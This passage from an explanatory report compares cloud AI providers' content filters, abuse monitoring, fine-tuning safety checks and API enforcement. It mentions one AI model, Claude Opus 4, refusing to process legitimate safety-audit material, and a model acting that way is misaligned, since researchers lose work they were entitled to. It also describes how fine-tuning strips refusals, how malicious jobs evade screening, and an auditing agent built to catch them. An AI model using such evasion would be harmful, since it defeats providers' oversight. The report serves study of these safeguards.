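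Because either score is enough to trigger a block, the combined method blocks at least as much as the probability method at the same threshold. It doesn't multiply the two scores, so it doesn't estimate expected harm. Thresholds set in the Google Cloud console use only the probability method, so "block most" there can be more lenient than the equivalent setting in the API.

### Microsoft

By default, Microsoft blocks medium- or high-severity content in all four harm categories, in both prompts and answers. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks and answers for known copyrighted text and public source code. A separate check for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default.

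Any customer can change the severity thresholds and set them separately for prompts and answers. The loosest setting open to everyone still blocks high-severity content. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers need approval to turn a filter off or to use "annotate only", which returns severity labels without blocking anything. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. In December 2025 a company could not become a managed customer, so a small company without an account team had no obvious way to qualify.

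Microsoft's "low" threshold is the strictest setting because it blocks content of low severity and everything above it, as *Configure content filters* correctly states. Microsoft's overview of its guardrails wrongly calls "low" the least restrictive threshold and "high" the most restrictive.

Severity depends partly on context. Microsoft generally rates violent scenes in fiction as low severity if they don't glorify violence, so a murder in the publisher's novel should pass the default filter. It also rates positive statements about an identity group as low severity for hate, so the strictest setting might block messages that defend a minority. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Japanese and Portuguese, and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

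When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the customer's software gets an HTTP 400 error. When it blocks an answer, the software usually gets no text, only the reason code `content_filter`. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that a long answer can occasionally come back in part. A publisher's software that ignored the code could then replace a full chapter with an incomplete one.

If its filter is down or takes too long, Microsoft sends the answer unfiltered, with an error message in the filter results. This keeps the service running, but a developer who needs every answer checked has to look for that error and decide what to do.

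Microsoft offers two modes for filtering streamed answers. In the default mode, it holds back a chunk of text, checks it, and releases it if it passes. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft guarantees in *Content streaming* that a signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of a violation, so a user could read more than 150 words before the stream stops. The developer then has to remove the text already shown.

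Microsoft (2023) at first limited asynchronous filtering to approved customers because of this risk. All customers can now use it, and Microsoft gives creative writing assistants as an example of a suitable use. The mode changes only the timing of the filter, so it would not help the publisher get an explicit scene through. Microsoft also charges for requests that the filter stops, including any text the model had already generated.

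AI agents can use tools such as search engines. If a customer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent's guardrail checks user messages and final answers for violence but not what passes between the agent and its tools, so the agent can send violent content to a tool or receive it from one.

### Google

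In July 2024, Google's Gemini API by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm in every adjustable category, according to Google's documentation at the time. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default because Google considers these models safe enough by themselves for most uses.

A developer can turn on the filter for each category and choose whether to block content when the probability that it belongs to that category is high, at least medium, or at least low. Google's example is a developer writing video-game dialogue, who might allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous.

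Customers cannot adjust some protections. Every Gemini model has built-in protections against harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. Google Cloud also has fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

Any Google Cloud customer can turn the adjustable filters off, but then receives no scores. The `BLOCK_NONE` setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google doesn't make it available to everyone. This restriction seems backwards, because a publisher that wanted to show its editors the scores might need permission, even though it could turn the filters off without it.

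If a filter blocks a prompt or an answer, the Gemini API returns an HTTP 400 error without the blocked content. The error code `safety` means a safety filter stopped the prompt or answer, while `jailbreak` and `prohibited_content` give a specific reason for stopping a prompt. During streaming, the code arrives as an error event, and the developer has to decide what to do with any text already on the screen. On Google Cloud, the filter instead clears the answer's text and reports the category that triggered it.

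Google doesn't update the adjustable filters on its cloud platform for model versions it has already released, so thresholds that worked in testing should keep working until the developer moves to a newer model.

### Amazon

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, must create a guardrail before Bedrock applies one. *Creating AI Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, Part 2* (Posey, 2025) describes content filters as an optional step in that process, so a guardrail can omit them.

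The filters work on text and images. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, they rate the classifier's confidence that a prompt or answer belongs in each category. In AWS's example, a single statement scores high for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content.

The customer then sets a strength for each category, separately for prompts and answers. At a higher strength, the filter also blocks content that the classifier flags with lower confidence. "High" is the strictest setting in Bedrock, while in Foundry a "high" threshold blocks the least. A company that switched services and kept every setting on "high" would get nearly the opposite behaviour.

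Turbot, which sells cloud-management software, reports in *Policy* that Amazon's web console sets filters to medium strength by default for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks. These defaults apply only if the customer chooses to set up a guardrail with filters.

Customers also choose what happens when a filter detects something. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes two options: `BLOCK`, which replaces the content with a preset message, and `NONE`, which only reports the detection. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, the report can include the category, the confidence level, the filter strength and whether the guardrail blocked the content. With `NONE`, a Bedrock guardrail works much like OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Microsoft requires approval for the equivalent setting on its four harm categories.

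Bedrock normally scans one or more chunks of a streamed answer before sending them. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* notes that this delays the text but improves accuracy. Customers who care more about speed can use an asynchronous mode, as in Foundry.

### Editing the novel

With Microsoft's default settings, the publisher's software would probably get an error as soon as it sent the scene. Microsoft rates sex scenes in fiction as low severity if they aren't extremely graphic, but it rates sexual activity "in explicit and graphic terms" as medium. Its example of medium-severity text is "We both climaxed at the same time", which could appear in many mainstream novels.

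The publisher can raise the sexual-content threshold to "high" without approval. It needs to do this for both prompts and answers, or the filter could accept the original scene and then block the edited one. The publisher can also apply the looser setting only to individual requests and keep the default for its children's books.

That may still not be enough, because Microsoft's high-severity level includes "detailed descriptions of sexual activity", which is hard to tell apart from activity described in explicit and graphic terms. The filter would therefore allow some explicit passages and block others, perhaps within one scene. The high level also includes rape and potential references to incest, with no exception for fiction, so a serious novel about abuse could be harder to edit than an erotic one. To get all of these passages through, the publisher would need approval to turn the filter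 off, and most small publishers probably wouldn't qualify.

The publisher wouldn't have to change anything on the Gemini API, because the adjustable filter for sexually explicit content is off by default. If the filter were on, even its loosest setting would probably block the scene, since the classifier would rate it as very likely to be explicit. The publisher could turn that category off and leave the others on.

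Google's fixed child-safety protections should not affect a scene between adults. But if they wrongly classify a character as a minor, perhaps because the lovers remember their schooldays, the publisher cannot adjust a threshold to correct the error. The error code would at least help the publisher distinguish this problem from one it can fix in the settings.

Bedrock would not apply a guardrail to the scene unless the publisher had created one. If the publisher created one with the console's default settings, the sexual-content filter would probably block the scene. Lowering the filter's strength would be unlikely to help, because a weaker filter still blocks content that the classifier flags with the highest confidence. Turning the filter off or setting its action to `NONE` would work better. If the publisher left blocking on, its software would have to check the guardrail's report. Otherwise,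 the software might paste the guardrail's preset message into the manuscript.

In all three cases the model itself could still refuse to edit the scene or tone it down without being asked. Turning off a filter also doesn't change the provider's usage policy. Microsoft, for example, still holds customers responsible for following its code of conduct.

### Errors and delays

The audit by Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from all three companies, but these are separate products from the built-in filters, so its error rates can't be used to estimate how often the filters block acceptable text. For Microsoft, for example, the audit tested Azure Content Moderator, while the built-in filters in Foundry use classifiers from Azure AI Content Safety.

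The publisher could run its own test on passages that its editors consider acceptable. If a filter blocked none of 300 such passages, its rate of wrongful blocks on similar text would probably be below 1%. Even at 1%, an editor working through a novel in 400 passages would run into about four wrongful blocks.

Two customers have complained on Microsoft's support forum that Azure OpenAI's filters block too much. Müller (2025) was using the service to transcribe psychology and psychiatry sessions for licensed clinicians in Switzerland, and reported that the filter blocked legitimate medical content. Support staff said they had forwarded a request for an exception, but nothing had visibly changed. Mujtaba (2026) reported that the service blocked harmless prompts even with the violence and self-harm filters set to block only high-severity content.

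Forum posts can't show how common such problems are, and these two may have different causes. If Mujtaba's prompts were as harmless as described, the classifier or another part of the service probably made an error. Müller's problem could occur even with a perfect classifier, because Microsoft's definition of medium-severity self-harm includes a person's wishes or experiences relating to suicide, which patients often discuss with a psychiatrist. The filter is supposed to block such content at the default threshold, so a different threshold might fix the problem.

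Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check content. A publisher's editing request needs one check on the prompt and one on the answer. Together these would add 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which few editors would notice. The delay matters more for agents. If an agent calls ten tools and the guardrail checks each call and result as well as the prompt and answer, there are 22 checks. If these run one after another, they would add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

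### Microsoft's abuse monitoring

A filter checks one prompt or answer at a time. Microsoft also looks for patterns across a customer's requests, even if the customer has adjusted the filter.

According to Microsoft, its system first uses classifiers to label harmful content in prompts and answers. It then scores the customer's overall behaviour, taking into account how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score. A publisher of erotic fiction could look suspicious on the first two measures because it would regularly send text that the classifiers rate as medium or high severity.

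If the system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model normally reviews the sample, and Microsoft doesn't store the text for that purpose. Humans may review it when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. These reviewers are Microsoft employees who need a manager's approval to see the data and can look only at content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there.

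Microsoft keeps the text for human review in a separate store in the customer's chosen region. Its data-privacy documentation gives no retention period for this store. An answer on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), gives a period of up to 30 days, but it may have come from a volunteer. OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or the model's answers, even when the customer uses an OpenAI model.

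When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Microsoft can suspend or end access to the models. A publisher whose requests were flagged, for example, would have to show that the text came from novels, which should be easy if it has kept records of which manuscript each request came from.

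Some customers can't accept human review. A hospital may not have the right to let Microsoft employees read its patients' records, and a publisher may have promised an author to keep a manuscript secret. These customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft doesn't store prompts and answers for human review or let its employees read them. The eligibility rules are similar to those for turning off filters, and some advanced models have stricter ones. Approved customers can confirm that the change has taken effect by checking that the `ContentLogging` setting is "false".

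The exemption from human review doesn't stop automated review. Microsoft can still limit an exempt customer's access if it detects severe or repeated abuse, and may ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid this. It also warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. A customer that opts out to protect confidentiality is therefore more likely to get a mistaken abuse notice, and needs someone ready to answer it before Microsoft cuts off the service.

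## Checks on fine-tuning at OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's closure of the service

Content filters and abuse monitoring apply to a model the provider has already trained and tested. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that the model's refusals depend on, so it can weaken those refusals whether or not the customer intends it. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that in 2023 researchers got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer most harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened its safeguards somewhat.

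A mistake at this stage can do more damage than a filter missing a harmful prompt, which may let through one harmful answer, because all of the customer's later requests go to the damaged model once it is released. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore check each job twice, first the training file and then the finished model. Screening the file costs little and stops a plainly abusive job before it uses any training time.

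### An OpenAI job from start to finish

Suppose the Spanish-practice site wants a model that corrects mistakes patiently and stays in character during role-play. The site must already be a fine-tuning customer, because OpenAI stopped accepting new ones in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the site needs at least ten examples, and fifty good ones are a sensible number to start with. Each example pairs a learner's message with the reply the model should give. The site uploads the examples in one file and chooses a base model, such as GPT-4.1 mini.

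OpenAI screens the training file before fine-tuning begins. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, OpenAI said it passed training data through its moderation endpoint and a second system powered by GPT-4. Its current guide describes the later test of the finished model in some detail but not the file screening, so most of what developers know about the screening comes from its error message. According to the message, a rejected file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to produce a model whose outputs would violate them. The message doesn't specify which reason applies, which lines caused the problem or how many violating examples would lead to a rejection.

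If the file passes, training starts. A developer posted the log of one job, run on GPT-4.1 mini in February 2026, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:31:07 | Developer creates the job; OpenAI starts validating the files |
| 15:31:14 | Files pass validation |
| 15:31:17 | Training starts |
| 16:18:34 | Fine-tuned model is ready; OpenAI starts testing it against its usage policies |
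| 16:29:37 | Test restarts after an internal error (attempt 2 of 3) |
| 16:59:38 | Test restarts again (attempt 3 of 3) |

Validation took seven seconds and training took 47 minutes. The job then failed because the test kept breaking down, so the developer never learned whether the model would have passed.

The test covers thirteen categories. Its name in the log, `refusals_v3`, suggests it contains requests a safe model should decline. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many examples in a category fail. The developer gets a message listing the failed categories, and can look up `moderation_checks` events for the results in each category and the action OpenAI took. The Spanish site might learn, for example, that its model failed on threatening harassment. The guide doesn't mention any way to see the answers that failed.

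Checks continue after a model passes the test. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

### What the test covers

Nine of the thirteen categories also appear in the moderation endpoint. They are hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, illicit advice, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions.

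The four that don't are "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive". OpenAI defines all four by reference to its own policies. "Propaganda", for instance, is praise or assistance for an ideology that violates those policies, and "sensitive" is sensitive data that violates them. A developer whose model has failed on "sensitive" can learn little from this about what to change, and can't use the endpoint to find out because it has no score for that category.

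The test also leaves out four of the endpoint's categories: ordinary harassment, graphic violence, violent illicit acts and self-harm in general. Some of these overlap with categories the test includes. But the developer of a comedy app could probably train a model to insult users and still pass the test, as long as the insults contained no threats and didn't attack a protected group.

Even where the names match, the endpoint scores existing text, while the test measures how the new model behaves when OpenAI sends it requests. The Spanish site could therefore run every line of its file through the endpoint, find nothing wrong and still end up with a model that fails the test.

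A test with many categories also gives a sound model many chances to fail. Suppose that a sound model had a 2% chance of failing any one category through bad luck. If the categories were independent, the chance of failing at least one of the thirteen would be

1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%

The real categories overlap, so the figure would be lower for the same 2%. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the share of jobs that fail, and a developer can't tell how much of a close result was due to chance.

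A developer whose model fails can add training examples in the weak categories. OpenAI suggests looking for ideas in its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. According to a reply in the same forum thread, teaching a tax-advice model to decline a request for help filling an ex-boyfriend's car with concrete means putting such requests in the training file, which the file screening may then reject. If that is right, the file screening can stop developers from fixing a model that failed the other check.

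### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Foundry and runs its own checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes these checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Before training, Microsoft checks the training data for the same four kinds of harm as its content filters do. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails with a message listing the kinds of harm found. After training, Microsoft runs a simulated conversation with the new model and measures how often its answers are harmful. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the model and gets a message that lists the categories and advises reviewing the training data and resubmitting the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check.

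Microsoft's file check seems easier to work with than OpenAI's. Two customers have posted error messages from it on Microsoft's support forum. The message in Cohen (2024), *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, has a field for the harmful lines under each kind of harm ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI"). The message in Ayala (2025), *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, gives a count of 70 for violence and has a field for sample line numbers. A customer who gets line numbers can read those lines and decide whether to remove them, while an OpenAI customer has to guess which lines caused the problem.

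Customers can't change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has let them change or turn off their content filters. Ayala's organisation had that approval, but its fine-tuning job still failed. The organisation was building a classifier and needed the lines that Microsoft objected to.

This problem will affect almost anyone who trains a classifier for harmful content. A model needs examples of threats to learn to recognise them. The finished model could be harmless, since it may produce only the labels "threat" and "not a threat", but Microsoft checks the training file first, and that file is full of violent language. Microsoft could reasonably let approved customers skip the file check and rely on the test of the finished model. It would lose some protection, because that test finds only what its simulated conversations bring out.

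Microsoft runs the checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's service. It doesn't store training data for them, and the only result it keeps is whether the customer may deploy the model. A hospital or law firm will welcome this, but it leaves little to examine if the customer later disputes the result.

### What developers complain about

Developers have posted many complaints about both of OpenAI's checks on the company's developer forum. Like the posts about Microsoft's filters, these complaints don't show how often jobs fail, but they show what a developer can find out after a failure.

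Developers most often complain that OpenAI rejected a file that had passed the moderation endpoint. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer had checked every line, and the endpoint flagged hardly any. Another, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, found nothing that scored above 0.001 in any category. OpenAI accepted that file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. A third developer, in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, deleted every example flagged in any category, which left 6% of the data, and OpenAI rejected that too.

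Several posters guessed that OpenAI used a different model to screen files. They were probably right, since OpenAI had described a second, GPT-4-powered system in 2023. That system might flag content that fits none of the endpoint's categories. OpenAI rejected the files only for newer models, which also suggests that it screens files for those models more strictly, although no reply in these threads confirms this.

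Several users reported trouble fine-tuning on political text. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic wanted to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using examples with some crude language. OpenAI rejected the file, though it had accepted the same task on GPT-3.5. It also rejected a public dataset of political tweets from 2018 that the academic tried next. Another person in the thread had also failed with election campaign emails. In a separate thread with the same title, a developer cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, and had to remove a few lines about politics by hand. If the file screening resembles the later test, that test's "propaganda" category might explain these rejections, but that is a guess.

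OpenAI's support staff suggested that the academic review the data, modify or remove problematic examples, and check the file with the moderation endpoint. Removing examples would have prevented comparison with the academic's earlier results. The advice about the endpoint was also poor, because many people in the same thread had already tried this without success. Support later encouraged the academic to try again. The academic also wrote to OpenAI's researcher-access and safety teams but had received no reply after a month.

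Other developers complain that the results change from one job to the next. One poster, in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, ran two jobs at the same time with the same data, differing only in whether the instructions were labeled "system" or "developer". One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reran a job whose model had passed, using the same dataset and settings, and the new model failed.

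Chance could explain some of this even if OpenAI's rules hadn't changed. If a test had 100 requests in a category and allowed at most five wrong answers, a model with a 5% chance of getting each request wrong would pass about 62% of the time. But the reply to that developer suggested a fault. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to keep the problem from recurring, and the developer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

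The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where several people's fine-tuning jobs had failed because of errors in the test. When one of them asked for release notes or a change log, the person who had replied had "no further information to share". Someone else reported that the fault was still there, and a later reply asked for the job number so that OpenAI could investigate. The fault came back in February 2026 (see the log above) and again later. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reports three failed jobs on two base models and notes that the February thread closed without an official explanation. These developers' models may have been fine, because OpenAI's system creates the model before testing it, but a job that runs out of attempts still ends as a failure.

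*Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal* is a post by a developer who was training a personal therapy assistant. OpenAI rejected the training data, although ChatGPT had responded well when the developer gave it the same material piece by piece. Talk of self-harm may have triggered the rejection, as it may have with the psychiatry sessions that Microsoft's filter blocked. A person could probably have resolved this in a few minutes by reading some examples, but the developer found no way to request a human review. OpenAI's usage policy allows appeals against mistaken enforcement, but the error message for a rejected file, as developers quote it, doesn't mention them.

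OpenAI could at least name the categories a file fails, as it already does when it tests a finished model. It may be keeping the details vague to avoid helping attackers, but Microsoft's messages can include line numbers.

### An AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

OpenAI's screening rejects legitimate files, but researchers have also got harmful training past it. A better check would look at the data and the model together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built one from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. Their auditing agent can read the training data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a set of 330 harmful requests and write its own code. It chooses which of these to do and in what order. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider sets the threshold above which it treats a job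 as malicious.

They tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five benign ones, with twenty separate audits of each. All thirteen were made with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the malicious ones had already got past the existing defences. The benign ones included some awkward cases, such as a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data.

With all of its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same rate, it caught 23.1% when it could only read the training data and 19.4% when it could only send the model the standard set of harmful requests. These two restricted versions loosely resemble a file check and a test of the finished model. Using the data to decide what to ask the model evidently helps a great deal.

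Suppose that a provider runs the full agent on 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 106 | 9,894 | 10,000 |

Only about 5% of the flags are correct. If the provider refused every flagged job, it would turn away 100 legitimate jobs to stop six malicious ones, and four other malicious jobs would still get through. The agent does well, though, at choosing which jobs a person should read. Its 106 flagged jobs include six malicious ones, whereas a random sample of 106 jobs would include a malicious one only about one time in ten. Reading 106 jobs is also manageable, unlike reading the thousands of flags that a filter on ordinary traffic can produce.

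The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid it, the full agent's detection rate fell to 6.2%. A version with fewer tools detected 45.3% with no false alarms, and a cautious provider might prefer it. Both versions were tested on only five benign models, which can't represent the range of things that customers train models to do.

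Some of the false alarms may also have pointed to real problems. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the error to weaknesses that the agent found in benign models, which had accidentally lost some of their safety training. Flagging such a model is a mistake if the provider wants to catch malicious customers, because the customer is innocent. But the flag is useful if the provider wants to avoid releasing unsafe models, and the right response is then to help the customer repair the model.

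The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4 because a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, refused to process some of the material due to its own safeguards against misuse. Both models are from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. OpenAI and Microsoft mention nothing like this agent when they describe their checks.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, the service that let customers start jobs by themselves. OpenAI set out three stages:

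| Date | Who can no longer start a job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires the base model underneath it. Many have until 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on that date, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last possible day can use it for about eight days.

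OpenAI's *Deprecations* already listed a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, and for o4-mini, a reasoning model that customers could also fine-tune. OpenAI seems to have no fine-tuned text models in ordinary service after mid-January. The company says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep an old model running, but this is unlikely to suit a small business.

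OpenAI also gave customers only three months' notice of the January shutdown, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires something faster. OpenAI's timetable doesn't explain the difference. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer had asked in the spring whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another reassured them that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet and that they could count on six months' warning.

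OpenAI told developers by email that it was closing the service because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and prompting is now cheaper and faster. It also wrote that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The closure also removes a known way of weakening a model's refusals. However, misuse is not mentioned in the passages that Sawers quotes or in those that a developer posted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

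A company might shut out unknown customers first because it was worried about abuse or because it was winding down a product, so the order of the stages doesn't show why OpenAI closed the service. OpenAI had also kept its newest models out of the service. Its guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family for this kind of training, so the closure does little to protect the models that could do the most harm.

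The commercial explanation is plausible. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model better instructions and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, thinks the market has split between a few companies with specialist teams, which train models more than ever, and everyone else, who have moved to working on prompts, tools and tests. The closure is still a sharp turn for OpenAI, which in 2025 compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

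Some customers will lose something that a prompt can't easily replace. The academic with the political texts needed a model trained on a fixed dataset so that the results would be comparable. A business that has trained a small, cheap model to do one task well may have to pay for longer prompts or a larger model. Both can take their training files elsewhere, but not the fine-tuned model, which exists only on OpenAI's servers.

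### Where customers can still fine-tune a model

A company that wants to keep using OpenAI's models can get them through Microsoft. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), posted on Microsoft's blog in February, states that existing customers can keep training those two models until at least the end of September and use the fine-tuned versions until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family, customers can train until Microsoft retires the base model and use their fine-tuned versions for a year after that. The same model can thus last considerably longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. It also has to pass Microsoft's checks, and a file that passes one company's checks may fail the other's. Cohen's file, for instance, failed Microsoft's check for violence even after being screened with OpenAI's endpoint.

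Google and Amazon offer managed fine-tuning too. In May 2026, Sawers listed Google's Gemini on its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock as the remaining options for large businesses.

The other route is an open-weight model. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers fine-tune such models without running the hardware. A service like this can still screen files and turn customers away. But a customer with some technical skill can rent computers and do the training alone, using methods such as LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. No provider then sees the training data, tests the result or monitors its use. If OpenAI's closure pushes customers to train models on their own, fewer fine-tuned models could be supervised. It is unclear how many customers will do this, because OpenAI expects most of them to manage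 with prompts instead of fine-tuning.

These checks were never straightforward for a publisher of erotic fiction. "Sexual" is one of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's test, and the definition, which is the same as the endpoint's, makes no exception for novels. A model trained to write explicit love scenes would produce sexual text by design. It might still pass if it wrote such scenes only in response to requests that it wasn't supposed to refuse under the test, but OpenAI doesn't publish its test requests or its threshold.

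Microsoft's file check also covers sexual content, and approval to turn off the content filters doesn't change the check's limits. The publisher could therefore be allowed to edit explicit scenes with the standard model but have no way to train a model on them. Before preparing a dataset for Google, Amazon or Tinker, it would be wise to get a clear written answer about erotic material and to check the base model's licence.

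### Training other models on OpenAI's outputs

Customers can also train a different model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. The smaller or weaker model learns to imitate the stronger one, often at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI tightened its rules on distillation in a usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026.

Under the new section, customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train "alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". Besides copying answers, the ban covers writing training tasks and marking schemes, building the simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error, choosing or filtering training data, and providing feedback such as scores, rankings and corrections. A contractor who uses an OpenAI model to grade the answers of another company's chatbot can therefore break the rule without training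 anything. The policy allows a company to compare its own model with OpenAI's, but the company can break the rule if it later adds the saved answers to its training data.

OpenAI still permits research, software development, product development and benchmarking within these limits, and a customer's contract may allow more. OpenAI describes the change as a clarification, and the basic idea predates it. ConductAtlas' *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI* records a clause in OpenAI's EU terms against using output to develop competing models, and classes such clauses as common among the platforms it tracks.

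The word "substitutes" is hard to interpret. If the Spanish-practice site trains a small open-weight model on its saved OpenAI answers so that it can stop paying OpenAI, the new model literally replaces an OpenAI model. The site would be taking a real risk, even though it doesn't intend to sell a rival to GPT-6. It would have a better case if it used an OpenAI model to label messages as spam and trained a simple spam filter on the labels, since a spam filter can't do most of what an OpenAI model does. But the site might otherwise have used an OpenAI model to filter the spam. A careful developer would ask OpenAI before spending money on either project.

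OpenAI says the rule is for safety, because training on its outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The concern has some merit, since a copied model runs outside OpenAI's filters and monitoring, and its owner may add none. But the rule's wording protects OpenAI's business at least as well as it protects the public. It forbids a competitor from training even a model with excellent safeguards, and it doesn't cover a model with no safeguards if nobody intends it as a substitute, though other parts of the usage policy may still apply.

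The rule is also hard to enforce through moderation, since a request for training data can look like any other request, and OpenAI can't see what a customer does with saved answers. OpenAI has had more success protecting its models' reasoning, the work a model does before it answers. This reasoning is valuable training material, and the new policy also forbids attempts to extract it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that in OpenAI's internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. This protection doesn't stop people from training on the ordinary answers, which every customer receives.

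OpenAI has permitted the same thing on its own platform. Its fine-tuning guide still recommends collecting good answers from a large OpenAI model and using them to train a smaller one, such as GPT-4.1 mini. Existing customers can do this until 6 January 2027. After that, a developer who wants a small model with a large OpenAI model's skill at one task will need an exception in their contract, OpenAI's permission, or examples from another source.

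## How OpenAI warns, blocks and bans API users

Most developers never fine-tune a model, so OpenAI controls them mainly by monitoring their traffic and acting against their accounts. In its early years, OpenAI also wanted to know what they planned to build.

### From application review to monitoring

OpenAI's first guidelines for developers set requirements case by case and listed uses that it would almost always approve. They ruled out some products, such as generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised the guidelines around App Review. That October it let developers launch as soon as they had submitted an application, provided they followed the rules. Two weeks later it dropped registration completely. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the October change as a move to an "outcomes-based approach".

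Review is slow, and a developer can describe a harmless product and then build a different one. But review helps the provider learn who the product is for, which may be hard to work out from the traffic.

The approval rule that took effect on 20 November 2026 brings back some review, but only for model routers and AI gateways, which give developers access to models from several companies through one account. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and bring their enforcement into line with OpenAI's. Without such a rule, a developer banned by OpenAI could buy access to the same model through a gateway whose operator didn't know about the ban.

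### From a flagged request to a lost account

OpenAI introduced its current system of checks with GPT-5, and the system also covers later models. It works on organisations, meaning the accounts through which companies use the API. OpenAI describes three steps:

1. A classifier sorts each request by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
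3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

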